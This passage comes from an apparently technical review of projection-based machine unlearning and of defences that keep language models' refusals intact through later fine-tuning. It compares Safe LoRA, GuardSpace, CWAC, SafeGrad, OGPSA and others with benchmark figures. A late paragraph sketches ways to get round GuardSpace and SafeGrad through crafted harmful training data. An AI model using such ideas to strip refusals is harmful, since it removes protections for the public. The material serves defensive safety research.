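|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, ascent with retain loss | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.227 | 0.312 |
| TOFU, SimNPO | 0.247 | 0.109 | 0.607 | 0.798 |
| TOFU, NPO | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.145 | 0.133 |
| WMDP-cyber, ascent with retain loss | 24.2% | 23.8% | 47.7% | 49.4% |
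| WMDP-cyber, NPO | 34.6% | 36.7% | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| WMDP-cyber, WGA | 24.6% | 38.2% | 25.5% | 55.0% |

SimNPO improved on both measures. With gradient ascent plus a retain loss, the projection helped the model keep some of the answers it was meant to retain, but its score of 0.312 is still far below the 0.846 it had before unlearning. NPO on TOFU became slightly worse on both measures.

The WGA result is the most informative. Without projection, WGA reduced the model to chance on both tests, so it removed the hazardous knowledge only by destroying the general knowledge too. Projection preserved most of the general knowledge, but also most of the hazardous knowledge. The model scored 38.2% on the hazardous questions with projection, compared with 44.5% before unlearning.

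### When forget and retain data share directions

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let the retain gradient be (1, 0) and the forget gradient (0.95, 0.31). Both have length one and their cosine is 0.95. A step up the forget gradient raises the forget loss at a rate of 1 and the retained loss at a rate of 0.95. Projecting out the retain gradient leaves (0, 0.31), because

√(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31

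After the projection, the retained loss stays the same to first order, but the update has only 31% of its original length. The forget loss rises at a rate equal to the squared length, so forgetting slows to about 10% of its original rate. With more retained directions, even less of the update may remain, however much free space the layer has.

Zhou and colleagues argue that projection does not weaken forgetting unless the forget gradient lies entirely in the retain subspace, since any remainder still points towards forgetting. They are right about the direction, but projection also slows forgetting. In this example, matching the original progress would take a learning rate about ten times as high, and the weights would move 3.2 times as far as they would without projection. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) shows that the harm remaining after projection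 is second-order and grows with the square of the learning rate, so a rate ten times as high multiplies it by about a hundred. A developer can therefore recover the original rate of forgetting only by moving the weights so far that the first-order guarantee becomes less reliable.

Projection protects the behaviour a model should retain, but an unchanged model would retain all of it. A high retained score after projection is therefore no evidence that the model has forgotten anything. The forgetting has to come from the loss, and it is complete only if the part of the update left after projection can produce it.

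### Projecting features instead of updates

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, measured how much the retained classes and the classes to be forgotten overlap inside an image classifier. They took the activations just before the final layer, which they call features, and found the subspace that best describes the retained classes. In the original network, this subspace described the classes to be forgotten almost as well, but in a network retrained without those classes, it described them much worse. An unlearning method therefore has to create a separation that the original network lacks.

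Their method, LOFT, freezes the network and learns a subspace of features that minimises

(share of forget-set variation kept)² + (share of retain-set variation lost)²

It then inserts a projector before the final layer that keeps, rather than removes, the part of the features inside this subspace, so only that part reaches the classifier.

Fang and colleagues used LOFT to remove four of the 200 classes in Tiny-ImageNet. Test accuracy was 0.5% on the removed classes and 74.3% on the remaining ones, compared with 74.6% on the remaining classes for gradient ascent with a retain loss and 75.4% for retraining. LOFT's main advantage was speed. Learning the projector took a quarter of a second once the features were available, while gradient ascent took 218 seconds. LOFT did less well in other experiments. Removing one class from ImageNet lowered test accuracy on the others from 76.2% to 69.4%,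 while gradient ascent without any retained data reached 71.4%. Forgetting 1,000 random images, which overlap more with the retained data than a whole class does, also lowered test accuracy by about 6 points.

In an ablation on Tiny-ImageNet, Fang and colleagues optimised only the retain term, and the network still correctly classified 87.8% of the training images it was supposed to forget. When they optimised both the retain and forget terms, this fell to 1.1%.

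In *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning*, Pathak and Das (2026) remove a single class direction from the features. They average each example's features with those of its nearest neighbours, scale the centre of the class to a unit vector g, and project it out. They point out that this only blocks the output, because the weights still encode the class. LOFT has the same weakness, as deleting its projector restores the original network exactly. Pathak and Das therefore fine-tune the last layers with a penalty of ⟨h, g⟩² on forget examples to remove the class, where h is the example's features, and an ordinary loss on retained examples to preserve the other classes.

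On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 0.1% on the removed class and from 94.1% to 93.5% on the others. With gradient ascent, accuracy was 24.6% on the removed class and 77.9% on the others. In a smaller network, both terms of the loss were necessary. Without the penalty, accuracy on the removed class stayed at 48.7%, and without the retain loss, accuracy on the other classes fell by 10 points. When classes are very similar, such as dog breeds, Pathak and Das remove only part of the component along g, because removing all of it would damage the neighbouring classes.

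They also trained a new linear classifier on the unlearned network's features to see whether the class was still recognisable. Its accuracy on aeroplanes was 10.2%, which is chance level, compared with 26.5% after gradient ascent. This is better evidence of removal than the network's own predictions. However, the fine-tuning changed only the last layers, so earlier layers may still hold enough information to recover the class.

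*FG-OrIU* (2026) combines feature projection with gradient projection. It pushes the features of forgotten classes out of the subspace they used to occupy and keeps retained features inside theirs.

### Repeated deletions and the return of removed knowledge

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* uses Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP) to protect earlier deletions from later ones. COP stores the leading input directions of each finished forget set and projects them out of every later update, including the retain part, which might otherwise restore deleted content. The aim is to keep earlier forget losses unchanged, because pushing them further would reduce general ability for no benefit.

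In one test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model received five successive requests, each to forget two invented authors. After the fifth, a combined score for general usefulness had fallen from 0.667 to 0.224 with gradient ascent alone, but only to 0.566 with ascent and COP. The model with COP also forgot far less, scoring 0.71 on a measure of how closely it reproduced the deleted answers, compared with 0.12 for ascent alone and 0.99 before unlearning. The paper attributes the 0.12 to the general collapse of the model, which is plausible, but the model with COP still reproduced much of the deleted text. With NPO on a smaller model, COP improved both usefulness and forgetting.

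In the runs without COP, deleted material did not noticeably return. Forget scores covering all requests so far mostly fell as the requests continued, so the interference showed up as a loss of usefulness. These scores are averages, though, and could hide the return of a few early items. Because every update also pushed towards forgetting, the sequence is a weak test of whether ordinary fine-tuning would undo the deletions.

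The experiments did not test whether retraining or special prompts could recover the deleted knowledge, and the paper warns against treating COP as certified deletion. The projection restricts only the unlearning run, so later training could bring the knowledge back. In the two-weight example, unlearning moves only the second weight. Further training on the retain set has a gradient of (1, 0) and initially leaves that weight unchanged, but training on the forget set has a gradient of (0.95, 0.31) and moves it back. New data that resembles the forget set could do the same, even if it contains none of the deleted examples.

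Traces of deleted content can remain in a model even without further training. Zhou and colleagues note that adversarial prompts and extraction tests can often recover content from unlearned language models. In their test on news articles, adding projection to SimNPO nearly halved the score for extracting the deleted text, from 0.178 to 0.096. A second score, with a target of zero, measured whether an attacker could tell that the articles had been in the training data. It was −99.8 before unlearning and −99.9 afterwards, with or without projection.

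## Safety benchmarks: keeping refusals through later fine-tuning

Safety benchmarks test whether a chat model still refuses harmful requests after someone has fine-tuned it. Researchers usually fine-tune on an ordinary task, then measure accuracy on that task and the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. Common tasks are SST-2 (judging whether film reviews are positive), AG News (sorting news stories by topic) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Many tests also mix harmful examples into the training data, to imitate a customer trying to remove the refusals.

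Some defences keep the fine-tuning update close to the alignment displacement. Others keep it out of directions associated with harmful prompts, and a third group changes the update only when the task gradient conflicts with a safety gradient.

### Staying near the alignment displacement

Safe LoRA corrects an adapter after fine-tuning has finished. For each adapted weight matrix, Hsu and colleagues take the alignment displacement V and define the projector

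Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The method multiplies the adapter's update ΔW by this matrix to get a projected update. It replaces ΔW with the projected update only if the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold.

The exact formula should do nothing. In Llama-2-7B, the matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted are square, so the inverse exists only if V itself is invertible. In that case

Ĉ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I

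and the projection leaves every update unchanged. Every similarity would be 1, and no update would fall below the threshold. Yet after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the exact version brought the harmful score down from 4.66 to 1.18 on the scale from 1 to 5. The matrix they computed therefore cannot have been the identity. One possible reason is that VᵀV was close to singular, which makes its computed inverse unreliable.

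The main results come from a different matrix, which is about 250 times faster to compute:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. C, which Hsu and colleagues call an approximation, is not a projector. It multiplies the update's component along each of V's output directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the singular value for that direction. If V is diagonal with entries 0.3 and 0.4, ‖V‖ is 0.5 and C multiplies the two components by 0.18 and 0.32. Doubling V doubles both factors but would leave a true projector unchanged. Some of Safe LoRA's benefit may therefore come from shrinking the update rather than choosing its direction. Comparing Safe LoRA with shrinking the update equally in all directions would help test this.

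Hsu and colleagues applied C to every adapted matrix after training on the 100 harmful examples. The resulting model had a harmful score of 1.055, compared with 1.058 for the original model. The attack success rate, defined here as the share of answers without a refusal phrase, was 3.03% for both. But this dataset contained nothing useful to learn, so discarding almost the whole update would have produced equally good scores.

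Fine-tuning on a mixture of 1,000 dialogues to summarise and 100 harmful examples is a better test. Plain LoRA raised the summary score (word overlap with a reference) from 34% to 50.7% and the harmful score from 1.06 to 2.63. Safe LoRA cut the harmful score to 1.30, with a summary score of 49.8%. It changed only 7 of the 64 adapted matrices, so much of the damage seems to have been in a few matrices. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed about 35% of its adapted matrices projected. After benign training on Alpaca, Safe LoRA reduced Llama-2's harmful score from 2.25 to 1.09.

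AsFT applies the same idea during training by penalizing updates that leave the alignment direction. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with GSM8K data, 10% of which was harmful. The harmful score, here a percentage of answers, was 56.0% with plain LoRA, 36.0% with Safe LoRA and 14.4% with AsFT. AsFT also had the highest accuracy of the three, at 26.0%.

AsFT's protection weakened as the share of harmful data grew. Its harmful score rose from 2.4% on clean data to 20.8% when a fifth of the data was harmful. We would expect this from a penalty. If the penalty equals ½λd² at a distance d from the permitted direction, and the data pulls the weights outwards with constant strength u, the weights settle at d = u/λ, so doubling the pull doubles the distance.

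CSULoRA, which Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, introduced in May, corrects the finished adapter more gradually. It keeps only the leading directions of V, enough to account for 95% of its energy, which avoids the identity problem. The method does this for both the inputs and the outputs of a layer, giving two projectors, P_R and P_L. These split the update into four blocks, according to whether each side lies inside or outside its subspace. The block inside both, P_LΔWP_R, stays unchanged. Each other block b shrinks by a factor of

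1 / (1 + λ_b), where λ_b = E_b / (E_in + 0.05E)

E_b is the energy of that block, E_in the energy of the unchanged block and E the energy of the whole update.

Suppose the unchanged block has 10% of the energy and the others have 20%, 20% and 50%. The denominator is then 15%, so the two smaller blocks keep 43% of their length and the largest keeps 23%. Even if all the energy were in one outside block, that block would keep 1/21 of its length, or just under 5%. The factors depend on a block's energy, not on whether it does harm, so a small harmful component outside the subspace passes through almost unchanged.

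Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 harmful examples. The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench (a collection of harmful requests) and the average score on IFEval (a test of instruction following). All figures are percentages.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: attacks | Llama-3.2-3B: IFEval | Gemma-3-4B: attacks | Gemma-3-4B: IFEval |
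|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| Plain LoRA | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6 | 81.6 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

CSULoRA restored refusals on both models but lost some of the new skill on one of them. Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but failed on Llama, where it ran at its default threshold of 0.5. Hsu and colleagues had found that the right number of matrices to project varies between models, so the default setting is a weak test of Safe LoRA.

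All three methods share the weakness that their trusted directions are not specific to safety, because the displacement also reflects everything else the developer trained between the two checkpoints, such as ordinary instruction following.

### Avoiding the directions that harmful prompts use

SaLoRA and GuardSpace both record activations on harmful prompts, but they put the projector on opposite sides of the adapter BA. SaLoRA projects the adapter's output to be orthogonal to the main safety features, giving (I − UUᵀ)BA. GuardSpace projects the adapter's input, giving BAP. On a recorded harmful input x, GuardSpace's adapter produces no output because Px = 0. SaLoRA's guarantee is weaker because its adapter can still produce output orthogonal to the safety features, which later layers may turn into a change in the refusal.

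GuardSpace, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, has two parts. Zhang and colleagues record a layer's inputs X on harmful prompts and compute C = XXᵀ. They decompose WC, which emphasises whatever the weights do with those inputs. The 128 components with the smallest singular values become the adapter's starting point, and the rest stay frozen. They then build P from the null space of C and train the layer as

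W − B₀A₀P + BAP

where B₀ and A₀ are the adapter's starting values. At the start the last two terms cancel, so the model is unchanged. During training, only BAP changes, and it gives zero on the recorded inputs.

The starting point requires C to be invertible, so Zhang and colleagues add a small amount to its diagonal if necessary. The projector, however, requires C to have eigenvalues of zero. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, C may have none, because 520 prompts of only eight tokens each already provide 4,160 recorded input vectors. In practice, the guarantee probably depends on a cut-off below which eigenvalues are treated as zero.

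In the ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the projector accounts for most of the effect. The training data is again GSM8K with 10% harmful examples, and all figures are percentages.

| Version | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| Starting point only | 52.0 | 28.6 |
| Projector only | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| Full GuardSpace | 3.6 | 28.0 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the starting point, and nearly all of the safety comes from the projector. The full GuardSpace method scored 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for AsFT in the same test. With 20% harmful data, GuardSpace scored 2.4%. On clean data, GuardSpace scored 2.8% and AsFT 2.4%. Nearly all of these scores are multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests about 250 test prompts, so the gap on clean data is probably a single answer.

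The protection depends on the number of recorded prompts. The harmful score was 24.8% with 120 prompts, but stayed between 4% and 6% with more than about 220. The protection also carried over from one collection of harmful prompts to another, which is better evidence of protection than a test on prompts from the same source. GuardSpace preserved ability less well on Gemma-2-9B, where GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.2% before fine-tuning to 70.2%, compared with 74.2% for AsFT.

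In April 2026, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argued that protecting weights alone cannot be enough. For a layer with input h and output f(Wh), a small change in both weights and input shifts the output by approximately

f′(Wh) ⊙ (WΔh + ΔWh)

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The null-space rule removes ΔWh, but WΔh remains if earlier layers have changed the input.

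This objection applies when a method protects only some layers, when the projection is approximate, or when a prompt differs from the recorded ones. If exact null-space updates are used in every linear layer, Δh is also zero on the recorded inputs, by the induction proof. Coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC), the method proposed alongside this objection, protects only some layers. It projects updates to the matrix that writes a feed-forward block's output back into the main stream of activations, and lets other matrices train freely.

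CWAC therefore adds a penalty on activations. It takes 100 features linked to refusals from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few features from a large dictionary. At every training step, CWAC runs some harmful prompts through the model and penalises any change in these features from their original values. This is similar to replay, but it preserves internal features instead of answers. CWAC also projects the gradient rather than the optimiser's update, so AdamW may weaken the protection.

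CWAC reduced the average harmful score across SST-2, AG News and GSM8K from 52.5% to 10.8% on Llama-2-7B and from 64.5% to 24.2% on Mistral-7B. AsFT scored 18.9% and 33.7%, respectively. The ablation gives less support to the claim that both constraints are necessary, because projection alone had a lower harmful score on Mistral than the combined method (19.3% versus 23.8%), although its accuracy was 4 points lower. The scores also vary between runs. CWAC's harmful score for Llama-2-7B on SST-2 is 9.9% in the main results and 15.8% in the ablation, a difference as large as many of the gaps between methods.

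*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, October 2026) describes WSR-Tune, which can block changes along an input direction for some of a layer's outputs and allow them for others. Null-space projection would block them for every output. WSR-Tune finds the main input directions U of a layer on harmful prompts paired with refusals, then trains the coefficients W̃ = WU instead of the weights W. Each coefficient describes how strongly one output responds to one input direction. The method freezes the 10% of coefficients to which the safety loss is most sensitive. For example, if one row of W has two weights and the main input direction is (1, 1), freezing the coefficient for that direction keeps the sum of the two weights fixed, but the row can still change by (t, −t).

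Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on clean GSM8K data gave an average attack success rate of 20.8% across plain prompts and three jailbreak methods, which rewrite requests to get round refusals. WSR-Tune reduced this rate to 6.9% but lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 39.0%. Using the same method to choose which weights to freeze, but without changing coordinates, gave an attack success rate of 9.2% and an accuracy of 40.4%. Most of the reduction in attack success therefore came from freezing sensitive weights rather than from changing coordinates.

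Freezing 1% of the coefficients worked as well as freezing 10%. A useful control would train in the new coordinates without freezing anything, because AdamW rescales each coefficient separately and so follows a different path after a change of coordinates. The safety and task directions also overlap considerably. On new examples, the frozen coefficients covered 53% of the energy of safety inputs and 36% of the energy of mathematics inputs.

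### Changing the update only when objectives conflict

When the gradient from the user's data conflicts with the safety gradient, SafeGrad (Yi et al.) projects out the conflicting part, as A-GEM does. SafeGrad then adds the full safety gradient, multiplied by a weight ρ that is normally 1, whereas PCGrad would alter the safety gradient too.

The safety loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's word probabilities and the current model's, which measures how much they differ. As with the retain loss in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, its gradient is zero until the current model's probabilities start to change.

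Gradient surgery can have a large effect even while the safety gradient is small. If the user's gradient is (3, 4) and the safety gradient is (−0.1, 0), a weighted sum with ρ = 1 gives (2.9, 4), which mostly follows the user's data. SafeGrad first changes the user's gradient to (0, 4) and then adds the safety gradient, which gives (−0.1, 4). A weighted sum would need ρ = 31 to produce the same step. SafeGrad can therefore stop a drift early, while an ordinary KL penalty would let the drift continue until the penalty's gradient had grown.

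In the main test, Gemma-3-4B learned SST-2 from 1,000 examples. When a quarter of them were harmful, the harmful score was 4.2% with SafeGrad and 53.8% with plain fine-tuning. Accuracy was almost the same, at 93.9% and 94.0%. SafeGrad's harmful score stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% as the harmful share rose from 5% to 25%.

It is unclear how much of this comes from surgery, because no run uses the KL loss without the projection. The choice of safety loss clearly matters. With surgery in both cases and only ten safety examples, SafeGrad's harmful score was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with an ordinary loss that trains the model to write refusals. SafeGrad still needs to be compared with a KL penalty that has a well-tuned weight and no projection. The same comparison is needed to address the weighted-sum objection to gradient surgery.

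The main comparison has no purely benign training data either. Such data creates almost no gradient conflict for SafeGrad to remove, but the KL term could still help because SafeGrad always adds it. SafeGrad used almost four times as much GPU memory-time as plain fine-tuning, mostly because it also has to run the original model.

Two other methods from 2026 extend this approach. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues filter conflicting task gradients using a subspace built from gradients, which can cover more than the single average direction SafeGrad uses. *SafeAnchor*, by Guo, Wu and Yiu, addresses a series of fine-tuning runs in different subjects. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the method constrains gradients with Fisher information and uses replay to correct the remaining damage. Replay matters over a long series because projection alone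 cannot restore a refusal the model has already lost.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronGuard* that refusals are fragile because a small set of neurons controls them. At regular intervals during fine-tuning, their method trains a simple classifier on each layer's activations to find the neurons that best distinguish harmful from benign prompts. It then switches those neurons off and trains the model to refuse without them, so other neurons have to take over. The next round finds and switches off some of those. This is meant to spread safety across the network, whereas projection methods try to keep it where it is.

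NeuronGuard also uses gradient surgery, but when the gradients conflict it chooses at random which one to correct. This can raise the safety loss on average, although Gao and colleagues state that both objectives always make progress without opposing each other. For example, when the task gradient is (3, 4) and the safety gradient is (−1, 0), correcting the task gradient gives a sum of (−1, 4), which lowers the safety loss at a rate of 1. Correcting the safety gradient instead gives (2.36, 4.48), which raises it at a rate of 2.36, so the safety loss rises when averaged over the two choices. To protect refusals reliably, NeuronGuard would have to always correct the task gradient, as SafeGrad does.

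Gao and colleagues found that the safety and fine-tuning gradients conflicted in a large fraction of steps when they fine-tuned a Llama model on SST-2. Part of their safety loss trains the model to refuse with key neurons switched off. An ordinary chat model has not learned to do this, so the gradient of the safety loss is unlikely to be close to zero at the start. How often the gradients conflict therefore depends on the safety loss as well as on the user's data. With NeuronGuard, they report attack success rates near zero on three models and six kinds of attack. These attacks target the finished model, through its prompts or by disabling its neurons, so they do not test how well NeuronGuard resists harmful fine-tuning data.

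### How far the scores can be compared

The studies differ in almost every part of the test.

| Study | Fine-tuning | Harmful training data | Test prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues | LoRA | 100 examples, alone or with 1,000 dialogues; none with Alpaca | 11 categories of harm | GPT-4 score; refusal phrases |
| GuardSpace, Zhang and colleagues | LoRA | 0–20% | Unseen harmful prompts | Moderation classifier |
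| CSULoRA, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | LoRA | 5% | AdvBench | Refusal phrases |
| CWAC, Peng and colleagues | All weights | None by default; up to 50% in further tests | Unseen harmful prompts | Moderation classifier |
| WSR-Tune, Kim and colleagues | All weights, or LoRA | None | AdvBench, plain and with three jailbreak methods | Refusal phrases |
| SafeGrad, Yi and colleagues | LoRA | 5–25% | BeaverTails | Llama Guard 3 |

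These differences have a large effect even without a defence. Three of the studies fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on clean GSM8K data. Kim and colleagues found that the resulting model refused every plain harmful prompt and solved 41.2% of the mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues measured a harmful score of 8.8% and an accuracy of 24.6%, while Peng and colleagues measured a harmful score of 52.2% and an accuracy of 70.8%. A harmful score of 10% would be a large improvement on Peng and colleagues' result but no improvement on the other two.

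The judges also measure different things. A search for refusal phrases counts a harmless but confused answer as a successful attack, and it can miss an answer that begins with a refusal and then complies. A moderation classifier detects unsafe content, so it may give a good score to a model that has become incoherent. A good score from either judge should come with a check that the model still answers ordinary questions well.

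Baseline settings are another source of doubt. In Zhang and colleagues' run on clean data, Safe LoRA and plain LoRA had identical safety and accuracy scores. This would happen if no matrix fell below Safe LoRA's threshold and the method therefore changed nothing. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran the other methods at default or recommended settings. They also tried a second threshold for Safe LoRA, which made almost no difference.

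Kim and colleagues compare four defences more consistently, using the same benign LoRA setup. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K and the two newer models on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. Each cell gives the average attack success rate followed by task accuracy, both in per cent. WSR-LoRA is the LoRA version of their method.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
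|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 25.9 / 36.2 | 8.2 / 24.8 | 5.8 / 25.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 8.3 / 31.1 | 6.3 / 23.0 | 3.9 / 22.0 |
| AsFT | 5.3 / 19.7 | 7.1 / 7.8 | 3.4 / 5.7 |
| SaLoRA | 30.8 / 38.7 | 9.4 / 22.4 | 6.6 / 23.2 |
| WSR-LoRA | 7.4 / 33.5 | 6.8 / 25.7 | 4.2 / 24.0 |

Safe LoRA improved safety on all three models but lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points. SaLoRA was slightly less safe than plain LoRA every time, which fits its weaker guarantee, though its settings may also have been poor. AsFT was safe largely because it learned little, though on Qwen-2.5-7B it reached 71.6% on GSM8K, above the 67.3% from fine-tuning all the weights. Each result comes from a single random seed, so differences of a point or two on the newer models mean little. The comparison leaves out GuardSpace and SafeGrad, the two methods with the best results on harmful training data.

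The similarity between the protected prompts and the test prompts also matters. Yi and colleagues took their harmful training examples, safety examples and test prompts from versions of the same collection, BeaverTails, so SafeGrad's low scores show that protection extends to new prompts similar to the protected ones. GuardSpace kept its low scores when the recorded prompts came from several collections, and Kim and colleagues tested with jailbreaks absent from their safety data. These tests are harder, although the prompts are still mostly explicit requests for harmful help.

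Only Gao and colleagues include attackers with full knowledge of the defence, in their tests of NeuronGuard. The other experiments use attackers who do not adapt to the defence. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows how Safe LoRA works might get round it. To attack GuardSpace, a customer could put an unusual phrase before every harmful training example, so that the model's inputs contain directions that the recorded prompts did not use. To attack SafeGrad, the customer could select examples whose gradients are orthogonal to the likely safety gradient. All the training-time defences also assume that the provider runs the fine-tuning, but anyone who has the weights can train the model without these defences.

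## Safety training that tries to keep general ability

The defences so far protect a model's refusals from later fine-tuning. But the safety training that creates those refusals can itself damage the model's general ability, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax or safety tax. Sun and colleagues define it as

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

where Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term more broadly and also counts the work of implementing a safety method. The size of the tax depends on the training and on the tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, therefore recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must come at the expense of the other. Measuring only safety would be misleading in any case, because a model that refuses every request would do very well.

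### OGPSA: protecting two loss gradients

In February 2026, Sun and colleagues introduced orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), which works as follows:

1. Every K steps, compute the loss gradient on a small batch from each of several reference datasets. The main experiments use two, with 200 examples each: general instructions with good answers, and factual questions with correct answers.
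2. Turn these gradients into orthogonal directions of length one by the Gram–Schmidt procedure, dropping any gradient that is almost a combination of the earlier ones. The directions form the columns of U.
3. At every step, replace the safety gradient g with g − UUᵀg.

Among all directions that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order, the negative of the projected gradient g⊥ decreases the safety loss fastest. For any such direction v of length one, ⟨g, v⟩ = ⟨g⊥, v⟩ ≥ −‖g⊥‖, where g is the safety gradient. OGPSA projects at every step, while gradient surgery projects only when the inner product between gradients is negative.

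Sun and colleagues trained two chat models on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They first used supervised fine-tuning on refusals, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the refusal more likely relative to an unsafe answer. After both stages, what they call the average gain on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 42.74% with OGPSA and 33.98% without it. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 32.98% with OGPSA and 19.74% without.

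This average is hard to interpret. It is the mean relative change on ten benchmarks, four for safety and six for general ability, so benchmarks with low starting scores dominate it. On Qwen, the refusal rate on toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, rose from 16.0% to 63.6%, a relative gain of 298% that alone adds about 30 points to the average. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, has an even lower starting score. Qwen answered 3.33% correctly before safety training, 0.53% after plain training and 3.03% after OGPSA. The 2.5-point gap between the two methods accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points that OGPSA added to the average. On Llama, SimpleQA contributes 15.8 points to OGPSA's lead over plain training, which is only 13.2 points in total, so the average would favour plain training if SimpleQA were left out.

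Ordinary averages, one for safety scores and one for general ability scores, are easier to interpret and are stronger evidence for OGPSA. All figures are percentages measured after both training stages.

| Training | Qwen: safety | Qwen: general | Llama: safety | Llama: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Plain safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 43.1 |
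| Weights averaged with the original model | 77.6 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 48.2 |
| General data mixed in | 73.7 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| OGPSA | 87.8 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |

OGPSA cut the alignment tax from about 5 points to 2 on Qwen and from about 6 to just over 1 on Llama, with almost no change in average safety. The largest percentage-point gains on general benchmarks were on IFEval, where OGPSA scored 12 points higher than plain training on Qwen and 14 higher on Llama. Mixing in general data preserved about as much ability but lowered safety by 11 to 14 points. That comparison tested only an even mix of safety and general data. A smaller share of general data might have done better, so the weighted-sum objection to gradient surgery applies here too.

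### How many directions, and how fresh?

The table shows how changing the basis during preference training affects Qwen. StrongREJECT measures resistance to jailbreaks, and higher scores are better in every column.

| Reference directions | Steps between refreshes | StrongREJECT | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.6 | 1.57 | 63.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 5 | 72.8 | 1.94 | 62.5 |
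| Truthfulness only | 5 | 70.7 | 3.17 | 61.7 |
| One, from both datasets mixed | 5 | 72.9 | 3.28 | 61.0 |
| Two | 5 | 72.6 | 3.35 | 63.4 |
| Two | 2 | 80.6 | 3.49 | 59.9 |
| Two | 10 | 65.0 | 2.91 | 61.9 |
| Two | Never refreshed | 65.1 | 1.50 | 60.8 |

A basis computed only once gave no protection on SimpleQA. The directions seem to become outdated quickly, since this stage lasted only about 78 steps (10,000 examples in batches of 128). But each refresh also draws new reference examples, so part of the benefit may come from the extra data.

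The evidence for using two directions instead of one is weaker. Two directions did better on IFEval here, but in supervised training the single mixed direction scored slightly higher, at 63.4% against 63.0%. Small gaps in these tables mean little, because Sun and colleagues give no error bars and report different scores for what appears to be the same supervised setting. On HHH, a test of whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers, that setting scores 90.0% in the main results and 87.1% in the ablations.

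Another ablation casts doubt on what the directions represent. With 200 school mathematics problems as the only reference data, supervised training left SimpleQA accuracy at 3.44%, compared with 0.79% without projection. The truthfulness data worked about as well, but the general instructions gave only 1.16%. The mathematics and truthfulness datasets both consist of questions with definite answers. Training on thousands of refusals may have made the model decline such questions, in which case the projection preserved its tendency to answer more than its knowledge of facts. The benchmarks do not test this directly. Sun and colleagues use only the unsafe half of XSTest, leaving out the harmless requests designed to detect excessive refusals.

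The OGPSA paper acknowledges that the method relies on a first-order approximation and sufficiently varied reference data, and that it adds some computation. Supervised training took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, 1 hour 49 minutes without it and just over 4 hours with general data mixed in. The paper calls for tests on larger models, against baselines with equal computation and against attacks that adapt to the defence. In the one test that used an automated search for jailbreak text, the attack succeeded on 24% of prompts after preference training with OGPSA and on 54% without it.

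### NSPO: protecting the inputs to each layer

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, December 2025) introduces NSPO, a reinforcement learning method that protects layer inputs instead of loss gradients. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a safety classifier scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The standard version of this procedure, GRPO, also has a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. Niu and colleagues argue that this penalty works against safety training because the original model is less safe, so they replace it with a projection.

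Before training, the method runs 1,000 examples of common-sense instructions, mathematics and programming through the model and records the inputs K to each linear layer. It then builds a projector P from the eigenvectors of KKᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.0005. During training, each layer's gradient G becomes GP. If the eigenvalues were exactly zero and the weights moved along GP, the outputs on all the recorded inputs would not change, by the null-space derivation.

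NSPO made both models much safer with little loss of ability. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain harmful requests, and lower scores are better. AlpacaEval tests how well models follow general instructions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. All figures are percentages.

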